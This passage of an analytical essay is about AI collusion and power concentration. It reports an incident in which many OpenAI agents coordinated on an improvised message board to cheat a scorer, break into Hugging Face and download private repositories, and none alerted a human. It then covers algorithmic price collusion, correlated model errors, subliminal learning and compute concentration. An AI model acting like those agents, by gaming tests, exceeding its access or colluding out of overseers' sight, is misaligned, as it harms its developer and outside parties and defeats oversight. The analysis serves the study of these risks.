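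The agents relied on names, promises and past messages to cooperate, and did not need the mutual inspection that game theorists study. Most of them were copies of one model working on similar tasks, which probably helped. Wijk and colleagues suggest this similarity as a reason the agents often understood messages that seemed to contain too little context.

### Why agents joined, and whether any refused

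Wijk and colleagues had an AI label the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack during the hour when it gained the most recruits. One agent could have several motives.

| Motive in the agent's reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learn about the scorer or gain access to it | 97 |
| Find solutions or other agents' transcripts | 89 |
| Gain shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Explore in case something useful turned up | 44 |
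| Carry out an assignment or a share of the work | 25 |
| Reset the program the agent was supposed to attack | 25 |
| Help other agents | 21 |

The investigators did not have time to check these labels in detail. If the labels are roughly right, a shared aim explains the attack better than loyalty does. A reliable way to fool the scorer would help every agent with an impossible task, so most agents could help themselves and the group at the same time. Apparent solidarity among AIs may have another cause here, as with peer-preservation.

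More than 90 per cent of the 533 agents active on the board at the time quickly joined the attack, though some may have taken part only briefly. These agents were not typical, because they were already using an unauthorised board, mostly to cheat. If the "tens of thousands" of agents OpenAI launched numbered at least 20,000, the board's 1,200 users were at most 6 per cent of them. Nobody knows how many of the others would have joined the attack if they had found the board.

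Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. One noted this and went on: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Wijk and colleagues describe one agent that refused to take part because it considered the activity malicious. Another kept using stolen access but would not delete or restart Hugging Face's machines. A third asked the board whether it could email a researcher to request some data, but dropped the idea after another agent vetoed the email as manipulation of a person outside the test. Agents rarely used the board to restrain each other in this way.

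Between three and six agents considered alerting a human, but none did. Some thought reporting was not their job. Others saw no way to report and did not look for one, and some raised their concerns on the message board instead.

This silence matters for Drexler's hope that one informer will expose a plot. If each of the 1,200 agents had even a 0.5 per cent chance of reporting, independently of the others, the chance that none would report was only about 0.2 per cent (0.995¹²⁰⁰). Either each agent's chance was even smaller, or the agents were so alike that they tended to make the same choice. The incident did not test Drexler's plan, because he recommends varied AIs with opposed roles and limited communication. OpenAI also had not asked these agents to report on each other. But a laboratory that wants informers evidently can't count on getting them just by running many agents.

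### Where the habit came from

The agents had learned to cooperate in this way before July. During a training run on 12 May, an agent that needed a missing file left a note in the store asking other agents to upload it. Others found such notes and wrote their own. OpenAI later reviewed its training records and found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for using improvised channels. It believes the habit grew out of training with an official tool that lets agents share work. In one training run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly level, but serious cases, such as agents sharing data they were not supposed to, rose sharply.

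Yudkowsky expects AIs to cooperate because each works out that it would gain from a deal. These agents needed only a habit of asking peers for help and a place to do it. Weaker AIs can therefore cooperate against their principals too, but a developer may be able to prevent this by no longer rewarding the habit.

OpenAI's staff had warning signs. An alert on 27 June led responders to an improvised message board, but the staff on call decided not to stop the test. On 4 July the agents' traffic crashed the store. OpenAI took it offline and restarted testing on 7 July. OpenAI acknowledges that the leaders handling incidents did not yet understand how significant the communication was. On 20 July, four days after Hugging Face announced the break-in, OpenAI linked it to its agents.

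People could still stop the agents. A large group of agents, including all eleven of the attack's most important coordinators, had already stopped running early on 12 July, for reasons the investigators could not determine. Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July, but only after agents had downloaded four of its private code repositories. OpenAI later ended the tests and locked away the internal model.

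### What follows for a world of many AIs

The incident counts as collusion in the narrow sense because OpenAI was the principal of all the agents, had not authorised them to cooperate, and was harmed by what they did. But the agents were trying to pass a test, not carrying out a plan against humanity. The investigators found only rare and weak signs that the agents were trying to deceive people rather than automated checks.

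The 1,200 agents came from two models made by one company, and most had the same goal, so counting them as independent actors would have been a serious mistake. When one found a way into Hugging Face, hundreds changed what they were doing within hours.

The OpenAI case is much weaker evidence about AIs from rival developers, which would have different training and principals, and possibly opposed goals. OpenAI's agents also didn't have to divide anything, since one agent could pass without preventing another from passing, whereas Yudkowsky's superintelligences would have to divide the universe among themselves. Wijk and colleagues mention reports that other companies' agents improvised message boards. These reports suggest that the behavior is not unique to OpenAI's agents, but not that one company's agents would work with another's.

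OpenAI had also switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. In later preliminary experiments, it found that the instructions and software it uses for public products could make attacks on infrastructure more than a hundred times rarer.

The evidence is stronger on the scale of the incident than on the agents' motives. The investigators traced 93 of 100 randomly sampled messages to the exact actions that produced them, and estimate that their data covered a little over 90 per cent of the activity on the board. But they spent only six days at OpenAI, which set the dates they could examine and could remove confidential information from their findings. They could not question the internal model, and at least 7 per cent of the transcripts contained entries that agents had falsified in small experiments.

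The transcripts were also far too long for three people to read, so agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the analysis. Instances of the same model had taken part in the attack. The investigators caught the analysis agents making mistakes and uncritically adopting the point of view of the agents in the transcripts. The investigators worry that the analysis makes the coordination look more impressive than it was, and they can't rule out that the model lied to them.

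### Fuel prices in Germany

An earlier case involves much simpler systems with different owners. Software that learns from past prices and sales became widely available to German fuel stations in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, studied what happened to margins, the gap between a station's retail price and the wholesale price.

There is no public record of which stations used the software, so the researchers looked for sudden changes in how often a station changed its price, by how much, and how quickly it reacted to rivals. They counted a station as a user if at least two of these measures changed suddenly within four weeks, which happened at about 30 per cent of stations. A good manager might buy the software and also earn more for other reasons. To separate the software's effect from the manager's, the researchers predicted each station's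 adoption from how widely its brand had adopted the software.

The table shows the results for areas with two stations.

| Stations using the software | Average margin compared with areas where neither did |
|---|---|
| One | No change |
| Both | Up 3.2 cents per litre, or about 38 per cent |

For a 50-litre tank, 3.2 cents per litre comes to €1.60. Stations without local competitors saw no significant change, which suggests that the software weakened competition rather than just predicting demand better. Margins began to rise only about a year after both stations had adopted the software, as expected if the programs learned slowly. Where both used it, a station became more likely to match a rival's price cut immediately, but no more likely to match a price rise. Matching cuts this quickly means that undercutting wins few customers, and it also lowers the cartel threshold.

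In the final version of the study, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) found the same pattern in areas with three stations, where margins rose only if all three adopted the software. In an article also called *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, two of the researchers, Clark and Ershov (2023), put the final estimate of the increase at almost 40 per cent for areas where every station adopted it. One station without the software was apparently enough to keep margins down, much as one human seller can undo high prices in Collina and colleagues' model.

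Since 2013, German law has required fuel stations to report every price change in real time to a public database, so that drivers can find cheap fuel. Pricing software could use the same data to track every rival's prices, so the stations did not need a message board to share them. But the researchers could not see which software each station used. If neighbouring stations bought from the same supplier, that supplier may have helped to align their prices, and Clark and Ershov want competition authorities to investigate whether this happened. They know of no direct evidence that any station or software firm broke the law.

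### Rents in the United States

In American rental housing, the common supplier is RealPage, a Texas company that sells software that recommends rents to landlords. The US Department of Justice and several states accused it of using confidential data from competing landlords to keep rents high. They also alleged that the software limited rent cuts and that RealPage hosted meetings where competitors shared sensitive information, according to National Mortgage Professional's *RealPage Settles With Justice Department In Software Steering Suit*. North Carolina's attorney general alleged that landlords in three of the state's metropolitan areas used RealPage to set rents for about a third of one- and two-bedroom apartments.

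If the allegations are true, there were fewer independent decisions about rent than there were landlords. A tenant who turned down one landlord and went to another might get a price from the same software, based partly on the first landlord's private data. The software still served the landlords' interests, so this would be collusion among firms against tenants.

RealPage and the Justice Department announced a settlement in November 2025 (Rico, 2025), and a federal judge approved it in May 2026. According to MLex's *RealPage settlement with US DOJ, states gets final approval* (2026), RealPage must stop using competitors' confidential data to work out rents and stop training its models on data from active leases. The company did not have to admit wrongdoing, and North Carolina's own case was still active at the time, according to WSOC-TV. The court has also approved settlements with two large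 landlords, Greystar in March and LivCor by the start of July (Fowler, 2026; Mealey's, 2026). None of these settlements decided whether the software or the landlords' use of it was illegal.

### What each case needed

| | OpenAI's agents | German fuel stations | RealPage's customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Principals** | One company | Competing stations | Competing landlords |
| **Goals** | Nearly the same for every agent | Each station's own profit | Each landlord's own profit |
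| **Channel** | A message board the agents made | Public prices | Confidential data passed to the supplier, as alleged |
| **Common supplier** | OpenAI | Unknown | RealPage |
| **Who bore the cost** | OpenAI and Hugging Face | Drivers | Tenants, as alleged |

The fuel stations show that systems can weaken competition without shared goals or private messages, as long as they can see what the others do and respond quickly. Separate ownership did not prevent this, because every owner gained from it. OpenAI's agents acted against their principal, but they all had the same principal. Yudkowsky's argument predicts that AIs with different principals will join forces against those principals, which did not happen in any of these cases.

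People also need to break up each kind of coordination differently. A court can bar a shared supplier from pooling its customers' data, and a developer can close a message board. The German stations had no secret channel to close, and hiding their prices from each other would also hide them from drivers. Clark and Ershov suggest that regulators could test pricing programs in simulated markets and flag any that keep prices high by punishing rivals' price cuts.

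## How many independent systems and powers exist today

The roughly 1,200 agents on OpenAI's message board were instances of only two models, so counting agents can overstate how many independent systems exist. Counting models can do the same if different companies' models behave alike. Counting companies can also be misleading if one supplier or government can command several of them.

### Shared mistakes

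Two good models will often agree because both are right. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) therefore measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. They used public results for 71 models from Helm and 349 from a Hugging Face leaderboard.

| Collection | Agreement expected if models guessed at random | Average agreement |
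|---|---|---|
| Helm | 33 per cent | 60 per cent |
| Hugging Face | 13 per cent | 42 per cent |

On Helm, accuracy affected agreement more than the developer did. The researchers' formula predicts 60 per cent agreement between two models of average accuracy from different developers, and about 74 per cent if both are one standard deviation more accurate. Sharing a developer adds only about 2 points. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found the same trend when it compared 130 models only with similarly capable models from other developers. A laboratory that buys AI reviewers from several developers may therefore get less variety than it expects, especially if it buys the best ones.

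Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which 20 firms rank the same applicants, each with a randomly chosen model, and interview their top quarter. If the firms ranked applicants at random, only 0.75²⁰ of them, or about 0.3 per cent, would get no interview anywhere. With the models, about 20 per cent got none. Five or six firms ranking at random would leave about the same share without an interview, so by this measure the 20 firms made only five or six independent decisions. But some applicants may have been unsuitable, and careful human recruiters would have agreed to reject them too.

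Agreement between models can have an equally innocent cause. Suppose two models each answer 80 per cent of questions correctly. If their errors are independent, they will both be right or both be wrong on

0.8² + 0.2² = 68 per cent

of the questions. Now suppose that half the questions are so easy that both models always get them right, and that each model has a 60 per cent chance on each of the rest. Their average is still 80 per cent, but they now match on

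0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (0.6² + 0.4²) = 76 per cent.

The models share no special weakness. They only faced the same easy and hard questions.

*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) reanalysed both collections with a statistical model that estimates the difficulty of each question and answer choice. The excess agreement shrank a great deal, and for some pairs of AI models it became slightly negative. But this correction can hide real similarity. In an analysis of OpenAI's models alone, the models seemed unrelated, because any question they all failed looked like a hard question. Adding other companies' models made the similarity reappear. Comparing existing models with each other will not reveal a blind spot that they all share.

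*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no forecasting questions and found correlations between 0.74 and 0.82, where 1 is a perfect match. High correlations are hard to interpret here too, because two forecasters who always said "50 per cent" would have a correlation of exactly 1, since they would miss by the same amount in the same direction on every question.

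### Shared ideas

Different models tended to give similar answers even to questions with many good answers. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, put 100 such questions to more than 70 models and collected 50 responses per question from each. They turned every response into a list of numbers representing its meaning and compared the lists. The average similarity between different models' responses was between 71 and 82 per cent. When asked to advertise a range of iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both used the words "Elevate your iPhone with our".

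Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that two answers to the same question will share a topic, vocabulary and format even if their ideas differ. They found that between 20 and 32 per cent of pairs with different ideas still had similarity scores above 0.8, the level that Jiang and colleagues treated as a sign of convergence. Ordinary pairs of answers passed that level two to three times as often, so some of the measured similarity does come from the ideas. Nobody collected human answers to the same questions, so these results don't show whether people's answers are any more varied.

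Schaeffer and colleagues also asked 15 newer models for metaphors about time, and 80.5 per cent of the 750 responses compared it to a river. The responses varied more when the researchers prompted for variety. An organisation that wants more variety among its AIs can therefore get some of it through instructions, without waiting for developers to train different models.

### Shared aims

Similar answers are weak evidence of shared aims. Two opposing generals who study the same map may both decide to take the same hill, and they will fight over it because they reason alike. Similarly, copies of one model may give a buyer and a seller equally good advice on how to bargain against each other.

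*Utility Engineering* (2025) tried to measure what models prefer by repeatedly asking each one to choose between two outcomes, then fitting a utility function to its choices. More capable models had more similar utility functions, even across model families. The researchers suspect this is because developers train their models on much of the same text.

Models with matching preferences might still not be allies. GPT-4o's choices implied that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Two models that each put themselves first could give similar answers in such a test, yet compete for the same chips. GPT-4o's choices also ranked the wellbeing of other AIs above that of some people, which is closer to what Yudkowsky fears. But the larger models in the study were more strongly opposed to gaining power by force.

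It is also unclear whether these choices reveal aims that guide behaviour. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) tested seven models by having them write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition. The models were told that a sponsor would pay for a particular outcome if their entry won. For some entries, this was an outcome the model had ranked highly, and for others it was one the model had ranked low.

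AI judges that were not shown the outcomes chose the entries with high-ranked outcomes 51.2 per cent of the time, no better than chance. When the researchers instead urged a model to do its best, the judges chose its entry 76.8 per cent of the time. The models could do better work, but did not do so for outcomes they had ranked highly. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) adds that a model's preferences shift substantially with the setting in which people use it. Two models that are similar in one setting may therefore differ in another.

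There is also direct evidence that models differ. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models on about 300,000 requests that set two values against each other, such as a request for a business case that promised guaranteed savings and left out every caveat. At least two models disagreed significantly on more than 220,000 of the requests, and most of the models diverged on more than 70,000.

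Many of these differences depended on which company made the model. Anthropic's models tended to put ethical responsibility first, Google's emphasised emotional depth, and OpenAI's and xAI's favoured efficiency. The researchers wrote the requests to provoke disagreement, so the rates would be lower in ordinary use. Still, the models differed when values conflicted, and such conflicts matter more for alliances than metaphors about time do.

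### Shared ancestry

Models with different names can also be related, because developers often train one model on another's outputs. *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (2026) gives the example of DeepSeek, which used its R1 model to train versions of Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama. Other programmers have trained open models from five developers on text attributed to Claude Opus 4.5. An attack that works on the original model may also work on models trained on its outputs.

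Hidden traits might spread in the same way. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they named subliminal learning. They told a "teacher" model to love cats, had it write sequences of numbers, and trained a "student" model on the numbers alone. The student sometimes then named the cat as its favourite animal. The trait passed mainly between models with the same starting weights, so the effect is more likely between versions of one model than between models that rivals trained from scratch.

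Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found the effect fragile even between such related models. It appeared when they trained a small add-on to the student's weights, a common way to save money, and vanished when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the wording around the question. Before training, one student mentioned wolves in 8.9 per cent of its answers. After training, it did so in 50.4 per cent when the test began with the same instructions as its training, but in only 12.9 per cent when the test had no instructions. A secret preference that weakens this much when the instructions change would be a poor basis for a lasting alliance between AI systems.

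### Who has the computing power

A person or company that wants to act through AI needs computing power as well as a model. The table shows estimates of how much computing power the five largest American developers use, measured in equivalents of the H100, a widely used Nvidia chip. It is based on *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) by the research group Epoch AI.

| Developer | Computing power used, December 2025 | Share of the five | Main owners of the chips |
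|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 28% | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 26% | Google |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 19% | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 16% | Meta |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 10% | SpaceX |

These figures are uncertain. Google DeepMind's could be between about 1 million and 2.5 million, because nobody outside Google knows how it divides its chips between research, customers and advertising. The five developers together probably use less than half of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute (yet)*.

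The rivals also depend on one another. Google competes with Anthropic, rents chips to it and, like Amazon, is one of its large investors. Microsoft has a similar relationship with OpenAI. In 2026 Anthropic also began renting chips from SpaceX. The cloud companies sell access to Anthropic's models to their customers, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) cites a report that they received $360 million from this in 2025, equal to 8 per cent of Anthropic's revenue. Google therefore gains when Anthropic does well, which gives it a reason not to cut Anthropic off, but it could also put pressure on Anthropic if their interests diverge.

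Ownership of AI chips is becoming more concentrated. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 63 per cent of the world's AI computing power in early 2024 and 71 per cent at the end of 2025. Google alone had about a quarter. Chinese companies had just over 5 per cent, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). This excludes smuggled chips and any computing power they rent abroad.

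Even fewer companies design the chips. If Google's 5 million H100-equivalents are a quarter of the total, the world has about 20 million. By the end of 2025, Nvidia had sold more than 13 million H100-equivalents, or roughly two-thirds of that total, and Google's own designs made up almost 4 million, or about a fifth. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of these chips and those designed by Amazon and AMD.

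### The effective number of powers

Economists often summarise concentration with an effective number. If the holders' shares are s₁, s₂ and so on, it is

N = 1 / (s₁² + s₂² + …).

If four holders have 25 per cent each, N is exactly 4. If their shares are 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent, the squares add up to 0.16 + 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.30, so N is 1 / 0.30, or about 3.3. The smallest holder adds little to the sum because squaring a small share makes it much smaller.

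Suppose that one authority can command the two largest holders. They then count as a single holder with 70 per cent, the squares add up to 0.49 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.54, and N falls to about 1.9. An outsider would still count four companies, and neither of the two largest has lost any computers.

For the five American developers, the formula gives an N of 4.5. If one authority commanded OpenAI and Google DeepMind, N would be 2.7, and if it commanded all five, N would be 1. Errors in the estimates of computing power matter much less. Even if Google DeepMind's computing power were at the top of its estimated range, N would be 4.1. The most important factor is which developers can refuse the same authority, and the formula cannot be used to determine that.

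The same calculation works for countries. Suppose the US government can command the five companies with 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power, and the Chinese government can command the Chinese companies' 5 per cent. The other 24 per cent has many owners, some of them American. N would be about 2.0 if these owners were all independent and very small, and about 1.1 if the US government could command them all.

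These figures measure power over AI, which is still only one kind of power. France has a small fraction of the world's AI chips but can refuse many American and Chinese demands, because it has its own army, nuclear weapons, farms and power stations. Shares of computing power will be a better measure of who can refuse whom if AIs take over the work of soldiers, officials and engineers.

### What open weights add

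Some developers publish their models' weights, so anyone can download a model, run it on their own machines and retrain it. Whoever does this becomes the principal of their own copy, with no developer above them.

Open weights let more people and organizations control AI without increasing the number of distinct models. If ten thousand hospitals run the same open model, they count as ten thousand independent operators but close to a single AI system. No company can switch off all the copies, but one flaw in the model can affect every hospital.

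The need for computing power limits how much independence this brings. A model with 27 billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights) takes up about 27 gigabytes at one byte per parameter. Simon Willison ran a model of that size, Qwen 3.8 27B, on a laptop in November (Willison 2026). A model with a trillion parameters takes up about 1,000 gigabytes. An H100 GPU has 80 gigabytes of memory, so holding the weights alone takes 13 of them, and serving a whole ministry would take many more.

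Research papers show the same divide. *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress* (2026) examined which language models scientists study and found that in 2026, work on the largest open models was concentrated on fewer models than work on any other kind of model. Among papers that used closed models, 95 per cent used OpenAI's.

Small users do little to change the distribution of power, as measured by the effective number, N. Suppose the four holders with 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent each lose a tenth of their computing power, which is split equally among 1,000 people who run open models. The number of principals rises from 4 to 1,004, but N rises only from 3.3 to 4.1. A few governments with large data centres of their own would change N more.

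People who run their own open models also depend on a developer to publish the next version, and the best open models are some months behind the best closed ones. That delay is acceptable for a town that uses AI to run its pumps, but it may not be for an army whose opponent has the newest model.

### The June 2026 order

A closed model can become unavailable within hours. In the second week of June 2026, Anthropic publicly released Claude Fable 5, a limited version of Claude Mythos 5. The company kept Mythos 5 to a small group because of its hacking ability, according to the Associated Press report *Anthropic Said Friday it Took Its Latest AI Models Offline* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026).

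On Friday 12 June, the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, ordered Anthropic to block both models for all foreign nationals. *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse* (Kim, 2026), citing Reuters, reports that his letter warned that military intelligence officials in countries such as China and Russia could exploit them. The order applied to foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic said it disagreed but, to be sure of complying, shut off both models for every customer, including Americans (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026).

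The government did not publish the order, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes, so its reasons are hard to check. A report from Amazon about a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards, apparently triggered the order, according to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*. If so, one of Anthropic's main suppliers set off the government action against it. Transformer called the decision arbitrary because it followed no formal test or agreed threshold for danger.

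The legal basis was also doubtful. Export law covers the release of controlled technology to foreigners, and an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog argues that this law is a poor fit for model access because the outputs a foreigner might obtain do not exist yet. A rule that would have added model weights to the control list might have helped, but the same administration had withdrawn it in May 2025.

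The Commerce Department ended the order on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's timeline. In a message that Willison reposted, Anthropic said it would begin restoring access the next day.

In February, Anthropic refused the Department of War's contract terms, keeping its two exclusions but losing a customer. In June, it obeyed a government order the day it arrived. It responded differently because the February terms were a condition for doing business, while the June order had the force of law. Anthropic was an independent power when faced with the first demand but not the second, although both came from the same government within four months.

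Customers could not count on a rival's newest model as a replacement. On 26 June, OpenAI confirmed that, under government pressure, it would at first offer GPT-5.6 only to a limited number of organisations that federal officials had vetted (RANE (2026)). OpenAI said this should not become "the long-term default" but cooperated. Within two weeks, one government had restricted the newest models of two competing developers, one by order and the other through pressure.

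Officially, the US government has no general power to license models. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* notes that an executive order issued that June says nothing in it authorises "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting". But Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the framework that followed in August is voluntary in name only. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* describes a series of interventions in particular companies without clear rules. A developer that has seen a competitor lose its best models overnight may feel obliged to comply with the next request.

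The June order covered two models for 18 days, and Anthropic did not defy it. It is therefore strong evidence that the government can stop a developer from offering a model. It is weaker evidence that the government could make a developer build something or use its models against the public, because it is harder to force a company to do skilled work than to force it to stop.

### Chinese developers and their government

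Chinese developers need official approval before they release a service to the public. China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, require a company whose service could influence public opinion to pass a security assessment and register its algorithms. The rules also require the service to uphold "core socialist values". A developer that refuses to comply can lose access to the Chinese market.

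These rules show what officials may demand, but reveal little about how often companies bargain or resist. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* groups Chinese chips together, but warns that this does not mean the government owns them. DeepSeek, Alibaba and other developers do compete, which gives their customers a choice. But it would be unsafe to count them as separate powers when a demand matters to Beijing, just as it would be unsafe to count five American companies that way when a demand matters to Washington.

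Neither government can easily recall weights that a company has already published. DeepSeek and Alibaba have published the weights of many of their models. Beijing could stop the next release, but a Brazilian company that has its own copy of an earlier model and enough chips to run it can keep using it whatever Beijing orders.

Pressure can also reduce dependence over time. Epoch AI reports that after Washington tightened its controls, Nvidia's official exports to China paused and Huawei overtook Nvidia as the country's leading source of AI computing power. By restricting exports, American officials lost some of the leverage they had over Chinese developers who needed Nvidia.

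### The refusal test at each level

The refusal test gives a different count at each level. The table applies it to one demand, an order to stop using the most capable closed model.

| Level | How many there are | Could they refuse? |
|---|---|---|
| Users | About a billion at OpenAI alone | No. The developer can switch the model off. |
| Developers | Five large American ones, with an effective number of 4.5 | They could refuse a customer or a rival, but Anthropic obeyed its government. |
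| Suppliers | Five companies with 71 per cent of computing power | They could refuse a developer, but are subject to the same government. |
| States | An effective number of 1.1 to 2.0 by computing power | The United States could. Others would need to have a comparable model of their own. |

The number of alternatives users have depends on what is demanded of them and by whom. If OpenAI doubled its prices, most of its users could move to one of the other four developers, and the effective number of 4.5 would be a fair guide to their choices. That number would overstate their choices if a government imposed the same restriction on all five developers. Users of open models could refuse either demand, as long as a weaker model was good enough and they had chips to run it on.

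Large users of AI also have more options than small ones. A bank that spends heavily on AI can negotiate with a developer, keep a second supplier ready and run an open model for essential work, while a person who pays a monthly subscription has no such protection. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that a small number of models, mostly American and Chinese, now support services in health care, finance and education. Many people therefore depend on a model they did not choose and may not know about.

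Suppliers differ in how quickly they can harm an AI developer by cutting it off. A cloud company can stop a developer's work in a day. If a chip designer stops selling, existing chips still stay in use for several years. The United States depends on TSMC's factories in Taiwan, but a halt there would at first only slow the growth of American computing power. The US government would have time to look for substitutes, as the Chinese government did with Huawei.

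Other states have the most to gain from rivalry between the United States and China. RANE warns that American limits on releases and exports could shift foreign sales to Chinese developers. A government that can switch between American and Chinese models can refuse either side's terms, much as Menelik could buy rifles from more than one empire. It would lose that protection if the two powers agreed on common restrictions, or if each offered its models only to states that gave up the other's.
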